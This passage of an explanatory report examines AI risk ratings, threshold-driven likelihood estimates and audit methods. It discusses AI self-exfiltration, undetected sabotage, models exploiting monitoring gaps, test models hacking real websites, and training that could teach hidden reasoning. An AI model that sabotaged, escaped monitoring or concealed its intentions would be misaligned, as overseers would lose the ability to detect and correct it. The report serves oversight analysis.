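In principle, each row is the product of its factors, and the total is the sum of the rows. This is a much better structure than a single cell in a matrix, because a critic can say which factor is wrong. But "high" times "low" times "low" has no definite value, so the last step is a judgement. Even rough numerical ranges would let readers check whether the parts add up to the total.

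### Threats that Anthropic could and could not undo

One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems that could, through sabotage, "irreversibly and substantially" raise the chance of a later global catastrophe. Under this wording, the rise in risk must be irreversible, and it may happen years before anyone is hurt. A model that secretly planted a flaw in its successors would be an example.

Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage would generally mean sabotage that nobody notices. This fits a hidden flaw, which engineers can usually remove once they find it, but not a model that copies its own weights to computers outside the company. Staff might notice the copying within minutes and still be unable to get the copies back.

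The August report allows for this difference by making separate claims about reversible and irreversible threats from models used inside the company. The argument about reversible threats is that a model would probably need many attempts to do harm, and many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models. Anthropic would therefore probably detect at least one, and could then deal with the problem.

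Repeated attempts are easier to detect than a single one. Suppose, for illustration, that monitors have a 20% chance of catching each attempt and that the attempts are independent. The chance of catching at least one in 20 is then 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99%. Poor monitoring is therefore enough if the company can repair whatever the uncaught attempts did. If the first successful attempt does irreversible harm, however, the relevant probability is the 20% chance of catching a single attempt.

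Anthropic therefore needs a different argument for irreversible threats. It concentrates on a model that copies itself out of the company and one that keeps running unnoticed on the company's own computers. Anthropic argues that it would probably stop either model before it did serious harm. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic can reliably prevent a model from copying itself out, and sees no reason to assume that an escaped model would do little damage.

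He also has doubts about the reversible case. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its past tests. The 20 attempts may also not be independent. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in Anthropic's monitoring, and if a model made all 20 attempts in such a gap, the chance of catching one would be close to zero.

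Both claims conclude that catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated". That may be good enough for a reversible threat, since the company gets another chance, but for an irreversible one a director would want to know whether "likely" means 70% or 99.9%. The argument distinguishes the two kinds of threat, but the overall rating combines them. METR examined this part of the report in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

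### The corrected February rating

In August, Anthropic also revised its published rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for February had rated this risk "very low", but the company now thinks the rating should have been "low".

The reason was a gap in its safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that check conversations and block help with such weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The February rating measured residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, so it included a reduction for a control that was partly switched off.

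Such a gap also affects the velocity rating. In the invented register, someone needs six months to turn a model's answer into a biological attack. An 11-month delay in noticing a missing control is 183% of that time, not counting the time needed to respond, so the velocity rating is 4. A register that recorded when someone had last checked each control would have given Anthropic a better chance of finding the gap before it published the rating.

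Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, which few outsiders could have made. It has also started writing some reports without waiting for proof of danger. In a February update, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its latest model had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that it was getting harder to be confident. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised for every clearly stronger model. OpenAI responds to the same kind of doubt by treating the threshold as crossed, which is more cautious because it requires safeguards as well as a report.

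### State laws and the White House accord

American state laws mainly determine which companies have to report and how severe a risk must be to count. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but they don't have to hire an independent auditor.

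The words "single incident" exclude slow and scattered harm. If fraudsters used a model to steal $300 from each of four million people, the $1.2 billion loss would fall outside the definition because it came from many separate thefts. A government's gradual dependence on AI agents would also fall outside it until it led to a single serious failure. The law has no test of irreversibility, so $1 billion of damage counts the same whether insurers can pay for it or nobody can repair it.

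New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

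Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The agreement carries out a voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before they know what to check. Those standards would be a good place to require separate ratings for irreversibility and confidence.

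### General guidance on AI risk

Voluntary guidance covers more of the dimensions, though loosely. In its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology treats risk as a combination of probability and magnitude. It asks organisations to document the risks that they can't or won't measure. It also recommends that developers safely stop building and deploying a system if its risks are unacceptable, for example because "catastrophic risks are present", until they can manage those risks well enough.

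The international standard for AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, builds on a general standard, ISO 31000. Under ISO 31000, analysts should consider likelihood, consequences, time-related factors and their confidence in the analysis. An organisation that followed this advice closely would record everything proposed here except irreversibility, which it would have to treat as part of the consequences. But the standard doesn't provide scales, so an organisation could also follow it by multiplying likelihood by consequence as usual and adding a sentence about uncertainty.

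In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, advise setting thresholds now, even if imperfect, and erring on the side of safety where data are limited.

The table shows where each dimension appears. "No rating" means the source doesn't specify a separate rating for that dimension, although a company could still include one.

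| Source | Likelihood | Severity | Irreversibility | Velocity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, code of practice | Estimated | Estimated | Helps identify risks | Helps identify risks | Safety margin when judging acceptability |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Considered when judging safeguards | Needed for tracking | Needed for tracking, unless the harm is instantaneous | Needed for tracking, unless the harm is irremediable | Risks that nobody can measure get weaker obligations |
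| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Estimated for three of four risks | Estimated for three of four risks | No rating | No rating | Safety margins; doubtful thresholds have counted as crossed |
| Anthropic, policy and August report | In words, within the overall rating | In words, within the overall rating | In one threshold and in separate claims | No rating | Can raise the overall rating |
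| California's SB 53 | "Foreseeable and material" | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | No rating | No rating, but only single incidents count | No rating |
| NIST framework | Estimated | Estimated | No rating | No rating | Unmeasured risks documented |
| ISO 31000 | Considered | Considered | No rating | Time-related factors considered | Considered |

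## How a likelihood comes to be set below a threshold

Under nearly all of these rules and policies, the company that runs a risk also estimates how likely it is. Within the company, the owner of a register entry usually supplies the likelihood that determines whether the board sees the entry. If a higher figure would mean extra work or a delayed product, the owner has a reason to prefer a lower one.

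A threshold-driven estimate is a likelihood that someone chooses, knowingly or not, because it keeps an entry below an escalation threshold. One test is whether the estimate would change if the threshold moved. Suppose the imaginary developer's risk owner puts the chance of theft of the model's weights at 4% a year, which gives a score of 10, below the board's threshold of 12. If the owner would have written 6%, for a score of 15, had the threshold been 16, the estimate is threshold-driven.

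A sincerely optimistic owner would write 4% in either case. The figure may still be badly wrong, but the owner would probably be just as optimistic about entries far from the threshold.

The choice of method is harder to judge. Suppose two sound methods give different estimates, 4% based on past thefts and 6% based on hired testers' attempts. The owner can defend using the first method if they chose it before seeing either result and also use it for similar entries. But if they tried both and kept the one that avoided a board review, the estimate is threshold-driven, even if the calculation is correct.

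In the extreme case, the owner falsifies the likelihood by recording a figure they believe is false to stay under the threshold. But the owner may also sincerely believe a threshold-driven estimate by the time it goes into the register.

### Why costly thresholds invite it

A threshold can make a tiny change in an estimate very expensive. In the invented register, a catastrophic entry scores 10 at a likelihood of 4.9% and 15 at 5%. If the higher score leads to a board review that delays a product, that tenth of a percentage point could cost $10 million in sales. Nobody has evidence about the theft of model weights precise enough to show which likelihood is right.

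Later events also seldom show whether the estimate was right. The chance of ten years without a theft is 54% if the true annual chance of theft is 6%, and 66% if it is 4%. An owner who wrote the lower figure will probably never have to explain it.

Estimates can also drift downwards without anyone intending it. Suppose an analyst's honest estimate is equally likely to be 4% or 6%. The manager accepts every 4% but sends every 6% back once for another look, perhaps seeing this as extra care with alarming results. If the second estimate is independent of the first, three-quarters of the final figures will be 4%.

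Tightening requirements in response to low risk estimates can lead to even lower estimates. In *Rational blinders*, Colliard (2013) presents a theoretical model of banks whose own risk estimates determine how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) they need. If regulators respond to optimistic estimates by raising requirements for everyone, more banks adopt optimistic risk models. Similarly, a board that responded to suspiciously low likelihoods by making its reviews more burdensome might get even lower ones.

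### Eight routes below the threshold

Each row of the table describes one invented risk in two ways. The last row is about the copyright judgment, and the others are about theft of the weights.

| Route | What the owner records | Score | Fuller estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the low end of a range | 4% | 10 | 6% | 15 |
| Splitting the risk | Four entries of 2% | 10 each | 7.8% together | 15 |
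| Changing the period | 1.3% a quarter | 10 | 5.1% a year | 15 |
| Treating steps as independent | 3.1% | 10 | 12.8% | 15 |
| Crediting an untested control | 4% | 10 | 8% | 15 |
| Narrowing the scenario | 3%, hackers only | 10 | 7%, all thieves | 15 |
| Counting only the increase | 2% | 10 | 6% | 15 |
| Lowering the severity class | $95 million | 9 | $110 million | 12 |

A risk's owner can set its likelihood below the threshold simply by choosing the low end of the likelihood range. If entries are scored at the upper end, as proposed earlier, the owner only has to write a lower figure for that end.

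Splitting a risk often makes sense, because hackers, dishonest employees, careless suppliers and burglars require different controls. But the board's threshold applies to the whole risk. If each of these four kinds of theft has a 2% chance and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^4, or 7.8%.

Changing the period has a similar effect. A 1.3% chance each quarter is a 5.1% chance each year, since 1 − 0.987^4 = 0.051. The register's bands are for annual chances, so an entry that used the monthly figure of 0.43% would score only 5.

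The owner might list five steps that must all happen for a theft to succeed: a thief tries, gets a password, reaches the servers, avoids the alarms and gets the data out. If the owner gives each step a 50% chance and treats them as independent, the product is 3.1%. But a thief who has already got a password is probably skilled. If that raises the chance of each of the last three steps to 80%, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 12.8%. The owner can also lower the result by describing the theft in more detail. Adding a sixth step at 50% would halve it, even if that step were part of one already on the list.

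The figures for controls are based on a 40% chance of theft without them. If the developer's security stops 90% of thefts, the remaining chance is 4%, and if it stops 80%, the remaining chance is 8%. The entry stays below the 5% threshold only if security stops more than 87.5% of thefts. For AI, there is often no good evidence for such a figure. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many controls for frontier AI are recent and some have no sustained record in real use.

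An owner who narrows the scenario leaves part of the risk out of the register. Here the entry covers only outside hackers, at 3%, and no entry covers the other 4%, from employees and suppliers. A narrow description can look like good practice because entries are supposed to be specific.

The increase over a baseline is often called marginal risk. Suppose thieves had a 4% chance of stealing the developer's old model and have a 6% chance of stealing its more valuable replacement. The owner records the difference, two percentage points. This could help the directors decide whether to replace the old model, but it doesn't measure how much risk the company is running. If five models in a row each added two percentage points, the chance would rise from 4% to 14%, though no entry would exceed two points.

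Ziosi and colleagues cite a precedent for comparing risks this way, a European transport principle that a new system should be no riskier than the best existing ones. But AI developers use several baselines, including human performance, their own previous models and their competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which the total risk keeps rising while each comparison looks acceptable.

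The owner can also lower the impact rating and leave the likelihood unchanged. The copyright judgment has a likelihood rating of 3, so reducing the expected damages from $110 million to $95 million lowers its score from 12 to 9. Reducing the estimated loss for theft of the weights from $1.1 billion to $900 million would take that entry off the severity list, provided the checker from outside the owner's team accepted the lower figure.

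### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

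Past launches gave little support to the managers' figure. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs. He thought great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew. For a crewed vehicle, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant the probability was close to 1 or should be.

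Engineers and managers were not always so clearly divided. NASA's managers estimated a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure for the shuttle's main engines, while its engineers estimated 1 in 300. The manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000, which was closer to the managers' figure. An independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

The rules for certifying engine parts are closer to a threshold-driven estimate. At first, NASA seems to have required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time it wanted to certify. Later it applied the rule to parts instead of whole engines, and it stopped counting a cracked turbine blade as a failure unless the blade broke. It limited one set of blades to 1,375 seconds of full-power running, which was when inspectors had found the earliest crack. Feynman notes that keeping this limit high was important because one of Challenger's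 engines would be very close to it by the end of the flight.

There was a motive for a lenient limit, but Feynman doesn't show that anyone chose the limit for that reason, and the engines worked properly on the fatal flight. He also leaves open the motive for the 1 in 100,000 figure, writing that managers exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "for whatever purpose, be it for internal or external consumption". They may have wanted to reassure others, or they may have believed the figure.

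### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had classified unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", so the design had to meet less strict safety requirements.

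According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, Boeing chose the severity class on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond in time. Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the aircraft's stabiliser as MCAS would. But it did not simulate the faulty sensor, which on the real flights also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots on those flights did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The severity class therefore relied on the pilots as a control, which Boeing had tested only in easier conditions.

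The Boeing case is weak evidence that the rating was chosen to fall below a threshold. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and the NTSB found those assumptions consistent with FAA guidance. That suggests Boeing was following an accepted method that was wrong.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, lists production pressures among the causes of the aircraft's flaws. It also discusses a 10-second test scenario by a Boeing test pilot, which it calls "catastrophic". This evidence makes it harder to believe that the assumption about pilots was a simple oversight, but it doesn't show that anyone chose "major" to avoid stricter requirements.

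The FAA was also optimistic about pilots, although it had no aircraft to sell. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) describes the agency's analysis after the first crash, which assumed that 99 of 100 crews would react successfully within 10 seconds. The analysis still projected up to 15 more fatal accidents over the model's service life if nobody fixed MCAS, but the FAA did not ground the aircraft.

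### Banks that estimate their own risks

Nobody can tell from a single accident what the same people would have estimated if they had nothing to gain, but studies of banks come closer to making that comparison. Regulators require banks to hold more capital against riskier loans, and since 2007 many large banks have been allowed to estimate that risk with their own models. A lower estimate lets a bank hold less capital, which saves it money.

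Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied 45 German banks as they moved to the new system. Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, so a company could have a loan from one bank whose estimate already affected that bank's capital, and a loan from another bank whose estimate did not yet. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default within a year. For the same company in the same year, the estimates were 22 to 29% lower where they affected capital.

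The gap between estimated and actual default rates was widest among the loans that banks rated safest, where a small reduction in the estimate saves banks the most capital. The average estimate for these loans was 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for the unsecured part of the loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose estimates affected capital, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier than they had reported. Competition could explain part of the gap without any deliberate understatement. When several banks compete for a borrower, the one with the most optimistic model may offer the best terms and win the loan, so the estimates on new loans will tend to be too low. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, but they think the interest rates suggest the banks knew about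 the extra risk. They also stress that their paper is not about outright fraud.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used American data to compare banks that had shares in the same large loans. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates of the chance of default, by as much as one percentage point across a portfolio. The pattern persisted after Plosser and Santos controlled for lasting differences between banks, such as a lack of concern about risk, which could lead a bank both to hold little capital and to make low estimates. It was concentrated in loans to private companies, where banks have more discretion.

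Trading losses provide a quicker check, because a bank finds out every day whether its estimate was too low. Banks report a daily loss that they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100. In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) counted how often large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada exceeded that loss between 2002 and 2013. A bank with accurate estimates should exceed it about 0.63 times a quarter, and the average was 0.54. But after a fairly large fall in a bank's capital (one standard deviation), its count rose by 1.17 in the next quarter.

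A poor model might cause a bank both to lose money and to exceed its estimates. To separate this explanation from a motive to save capital, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of a regulatory threshold. A bank that exceeds its estimate five times in a year faces closer supervision and a higher capital requirement. Banks just over this threshold exceeded their estimates almost five times as often in the next quarter as banks just under it. Begley and colleagues argue that model quality is unlikely to change sharply at the threshold, but that incentives do, because a bank over it already faces much of the penalty.

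This threshold seems to have made the banks just under it more careful, because it penalises estimates that turn out too low. An escalation threshold in a risk register penalises high estimates instead. The developer could not easily copy the banks' version for catastrophic risks, since it would have to wait for several catastrophes to find out whose estimates were too low.

Banks can lower their risk estimates without breaking any rule. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported trading risk varies systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of past data a bank uses. Each of those choices might be defensible on its own, but they also found that banks with little capital tend to choose less conservative methods.

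These studies are the best evidence that incentives lower risk estimates, because they cover many estimates and test other explanations. They can't show what anyone at a particular bank intended. They also cover risks with plenty of data. An AI developer's staff have even more freedom in estimating the chance of a catastrophe, but there is no similar study of whether they use that freedom.

### Anthropic's argument about its own policy

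Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy attached severe consequences to crossing a threshold. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, the company had to have matching safeguards or pause development and deployment. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic changed the policy partly because the old version gave the company an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. These thresholds were for capability rather than likelihood, but the owner of a register entry has the same incentive.

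The employee who led the rewrite has described enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track, but said he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. His account is useful evidence of the pressure, though he had a reason to emphasise the policy's faults because he wanted to change it.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and turned some of the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. It kept the safeguards it already had. It can now describe a risk as high in its risk reports without automatically having to stop work.

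This should make it easier to be honest, but it removes some of the protection the threshold was meant to provide. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. On balance, they still prefer it to a commitment the company wouldn't keep, and they had already thought a pause unlikely. They also point out that Anthropic still largely judges itself.

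The old policy had an escape clause that allowed Anthropic to weaken its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. Williams and Freund argue that relying on this clause would have given the company a reason to call the marginal increase in risk small even when it wasn't. The new policy requires a board vote for such arguments, and a company that wanted to avoid the vote could rate the total risk as low instead. That incentive should be weaker, though, because a vote is a much smaller burden than a pause.

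No AI developer is publicly documented to have set a likelihood in its risk register to keep an entry below a threshold. But no developer has published its register, so the lack of a known case is poor evidence that this doesn't happen. The closest published error is Anthropic's February rating for known chemical and biological weapons, which the company later corrected. Nothing Anthropic has published suggests that it chose the rating to avoid a threshold.

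Developers have also chosen the more cautious option when it was burdensome. OpenAI treated thresholds as crossed when it was unsure whether they had been. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low.

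## How auditors test likelihood estimates

An auditor can test an estimated 4% chance of theft by finding out how the risk's owner arrived at it, and whether people with no stake in the answer would arrive at something similar. The auditor can't compare the estimate with the true chance, because nobody knows it. Financial auditors face the same difficulty when a bank estimates how many of its loans will go unpaid. Their standards include the international *ISA 540 (Revised), Auditing Accounting Estimates and Related Disclosures*, and *AS 2501* from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. Both deal with company accounts, but most of their methods also work on a risk register.

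The table starts with a quick calculation that shows which entries need the other tests. Bunching comes last because it tests many entries together.

| Test | Records the auditor needs | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to threshold | Scales, threshold and the calculation behind the estimate | A small error would change who sees the entry |
| Evidence tracing | Test reports, logs, data and the names of people consulted | The evidence doesn't justify the figure |
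| Revision history | Every dated version, and the date the owner learned of the threshold or its cost | Something other than evidence may have lowered the estimate |
| Coherence | The whole register, budgets, insurance papers and board papers | At least one of the company's figures is wrong |
| Blind re-estimation | Evidence without the owner's figure, and each expert's answers | Informed outsiders think the risk is higher |
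| Bunching | Many estimates near the threshold | The estimates as a group may be responding to the threshold |

In the examples below, the owner of the entry for theft of the model's weights puts the chance at 4% a year, which gives a score of 10. At 5%, the entry would score 15 and go to the board. The imaginary developer has not yet adopted a severity list or started scoring entries at the upper end of their ranges, so this estimate alone determines whether the directors see the entry. Even with those rules in place, an auditor would still need the tests, because owners could skew their figures there too.

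### Distance to the threshold

The owner multiplied a 40% chance that capable thieves try in a given year by a 10% chance that security fails to stop them, which gives 4%. If either figure were a quarter higher, at 50% or 12.5%, the result would be 5%.

To judge whether that distance matters, the auditor compares it with the uncertainty in the estimate. The four entries below all have an impact rating of 5, so each would go to the board at a likelihood of 5%.

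| Entry (invented) | Estimate | Increase needed to reach 5% | Increase the evidence allows | Test further? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | 4% | 1.25 times | 3 times (medium confidence) | Yes |
| Payment shutdown | 1% | 5 times | 9.1 times | Yes |
| Biological attack | 0.5% | 10 times | 10 times | Yes |
| Transformer fire | 1% | 5 times | 1.2 times | No |

The transformer fire would cross the threshold only if it were five times as likely as its owner estimates. The record of 100 past fires rules that out, so the auditor does not need to examine the estimate further. The other three risks could fall on either side of the threshold.

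The same calculation shows which assumptions to examine. The PCAOB tells auditors to treat an assumption as significant if small changes in it can greatly change the estimate. In the theft entry, one such assumption is that security stops 90% of attempts. The auditor should also check how close the loss estimate is to the next band on the impact scale, since raising a $95 million loss by about 5% would move it into that band.

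A short distance is no sign of bias. Some honest estimates will fall near any line the company draws.

### Tracing the estimate to its evidence

The auditor then traces each number back to a document, a set of data or a named person's judgement.

The 40% comes from an industry survey, in which 20 of 50 technology companies had faced a serious break-in attempt that year. None was an AI developer, which thieves may find more attractive. The 90% comes from testers whom the company hired to try to steal a dummy file. Security stopped 16 of their 20 attempts, two succeeded, and the testers ran out of time on the last two. The owner counted the two unfinished attempts as stopped.

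| How the owner could count the unfinished attempts | Share stopped | Chance of theft in a year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stopped | 18 of 20 (90%) | 4% | 10 |
| Left out | 16 of 18 (89%) | 4.4% | 10 |
| As thefts | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8% | 15 |

Without more information, leaving them out seems most sensible, and it keeps the entry below the line. But the evidence is too weak to show which side of the line the risk belongs on. With only 18 attempts, the 95% range for the share that get past security runs from about 1.4% to 35%, so the annual chance of theft could be from 0.6% to 14%, even if the 40% chance that thieves try is exactly right. If that chance is 45% instead, the central estimate reaches 5%.

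The auditor also needs proof, such as logs, that each control was running, because a design document shows only that somebody planned the control. Anthropic's corrected rating for chemical and biological weapons is an example. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people used the channels where the company's classifiers were off and generated around 133 million exchanges.

Asking a company for details can lead it to change its answer. One issue in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was whether training had put pressure on the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which could teach the model to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first said the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

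Under ISA 540, auditors must not favour evidence that supports the company's figure. An auditor checking the theft entry should therefore ask for every break-in test the company commissioned, including any the entry's owner didn't cite.

### METR's review of a "very low" rating

The best public example of evidence tracing at an AI developer is METR's 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. The model had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that the tests could no longer rule much out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

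The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covered both an employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45%. Even if all 16 had chosen it, the survey would have only weakly supported "very low".

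Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participants believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been 15 answers below 50% and one missing.

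METR also thought Anthropic had defined the danger too narrowly. People might keep choosing the direction of research while AI did all the programming, experiments and analysis. This would not be full automation, but it could still speed up AI progress enormously.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests supported this, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. The rating was probably right, but Anthropic's report did not give readers good reason to believe it. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report's evidence alone.

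METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* has a similar result. METR accepted the rating "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak and doubted that a small employee survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. Here too, METR was more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is good evidence, but it isn't available when someone is deciding whether to release a model.

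### The history of revisions

A figure can have evidence behind it and still have moved for another reason. To check, the auditor puts the versions of the entry and the events around them in order:

- **20 January.** The testers report their results. The owner counts the unfinished attempts as thefts and writes 8%.
- **3 March.** The product team tells the owner that a board review would delay a launch by six weeks.
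- **9 March.** The owner changes the estimate to 4%. Nobody has run another test.

An owner who lowers a likelihood estimate just before the entry is due to go to the board may be trying to keep it below the escalation threshold, or may have reread the report and decided that the first draft was too harsh. The auditor should ask for the reason and for any supporting evidence written at the time. It also helps to check what else the owner revised that week. An owner who reviewed ten entries and raised some of them is more believable than one who reopened only the entry that was about to go to the board.

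The auditor should also look for selective checking, where only answers that point in one direction get a second look. Anthropic followed up with the five employees whose answers implied more risk, but apparently not with the other 11, some of whom might also have misread the question. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, and it rated the issue as minor. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by following up with everyone or with a random sample.

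An owner can also lower an estimate gradually, from 8% to 6.5%, then 5.5%, then 4.8%. Each cut is less than a fifth of the previous estimate and might look too small to question. The PCAOB therefore asks auditors to look for bias in the cumulative effect of changes.

Under ISA 540, the auditor also compares earlier estimates with what happened. This isn't possible for catastrophes that have never occurred, but it may be possible for the steps that lead to them. If the owner predicted that five employees a year would give their passwords to a fake website, and 15 did, the owner's other estimates about thieves deserve a closer look. Under the standard, auditors should not fault a judgement that was reasonable given the information available at the time.

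A clean history proves very little. An owner who knew the threshold before writing the first draft could have started at 4%.

### Coherence with the company's other figures

Other people in the company have often estimated the same risk for another purpose, so auditors can compare their figures with the register's. In April, the developer's head of security put the chance of theft at 8% a year in a request for $3 million for faster alarms. That differs from the register's figure, so at least one of the two must be wrong. The 8% may be too high, since someone asking for money has a reason to overstate the danger, but the risk's owner still has to explain the difference.

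ISA 540 requires auditors who test a company's assumptions to check them against each other and against those behind its other estimates. For example, if the personnel department estimates a 5% chance that an employee will steal the model's weights, the risk register can't consistently give a 4% chance that anyone will steal them.

Auditors can use an insurance quote as an outside opinion on a likelihood estimate. Suppose an insurer would charge $9 million a year for a policy that pays $100 million if anyone steals a model's weights, and that it expects to pay out 60% of what it collects. It then expects to pay $5.4 million a year on this policy, which implies a 5.4% annual chance of theft. This is only a rough guide, because insurers often charge extra for risks they don't understand.

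The auditor also has to recombine split entries and convert every estimate to the same period. The four kinds of theft in the earlier example have a combined chance of 7.8% only if they are independent. If the same event would cause all four, the combined chance is still 2%, so the auditor has to find out how the entries are related before concluding that together they exceed the threshold. The auditor needs the whole register to do this, including closed entries and those too small to report.

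### Blind re-estimation

If the entry still looks doubtful, the auditor can ask other people, who don't know the threshold or the owner's figure, to estimate the likelihood themselves. The SEC, which regulates American financial markets, warns that even auditors can anchor on management's estimates, meaning that they start from the company's number and don't move far enough from it.

Structured expert elicitation is a way of collecting such judgements under fixed rules. The Delphi technique, which Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend to AI companies, lets experts take part remotely and anonymously. For the theft entry, the auditor could:

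1. Write a question with only one reading, such as "What is the chance that someone obtains a complete copy of the weights without permission in the next 12 months?"
2. Choose five security specialists who don't work for the owner, and record any ties they have to the company.
3. Give them the testers' full report, the industry survey and a description of the network, but not the owner's estimate, the threshold or the launch date.
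4. Ask each of them privately for a best estimate, a range and the reasons.
5. Show everyone the answers and reasons without names, and let them revise.
6. Combine the final answers by a rule chosen before anyone answered.

The result can depend on how the auditor combines the answers. If the five say 2%, 3%, 4%, 6% and 20%, the median is 4% and the average is 7%, so the entry goes to the board only if the auditor uses the average. Either rule is defensible, but only if the auditor chooses it before seeing the answers.

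To keep the threshold secret, the experts should answer in percentages, because a form showing the register's bands would reveal where the thresholds are. The auditor can also mix in entries that are far from any threshold, so that the experts can't tell which entry matters. Anthropic's survey named the threshold in its title and opened with an explanation that the answers were a main input for ruling that threshold in or out. The key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could lead employees to understate what the model could do, and recommended neutral wording, more participants and either a "<1%" option or letting participants enter any percentage.

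The auditor should keep a record that would let someone else repeat the exercise. It should include the question, how the auditor chose the experts, the evidence they saw, every answer from every round, the reasons they gave, the rule for combining the answers, and which experts did not answer.

Suppose the final answers are 3%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 15%, with a median of 7%. Four of the five experts would send the entry to the board. But the owner's 4% is within their range, so the panel's answers suggest that it is optimistic but don't show that it is unreasonable. If the panel had also settled on 4%, the figure would be reasonable even if the owner had chosen it for a bad reason.

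### A panel of 272 experts

A company could also compare its register with a much larger study. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. The panel included academics, policymakers, staff of government AI safety institutes and risk managers from large companies, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

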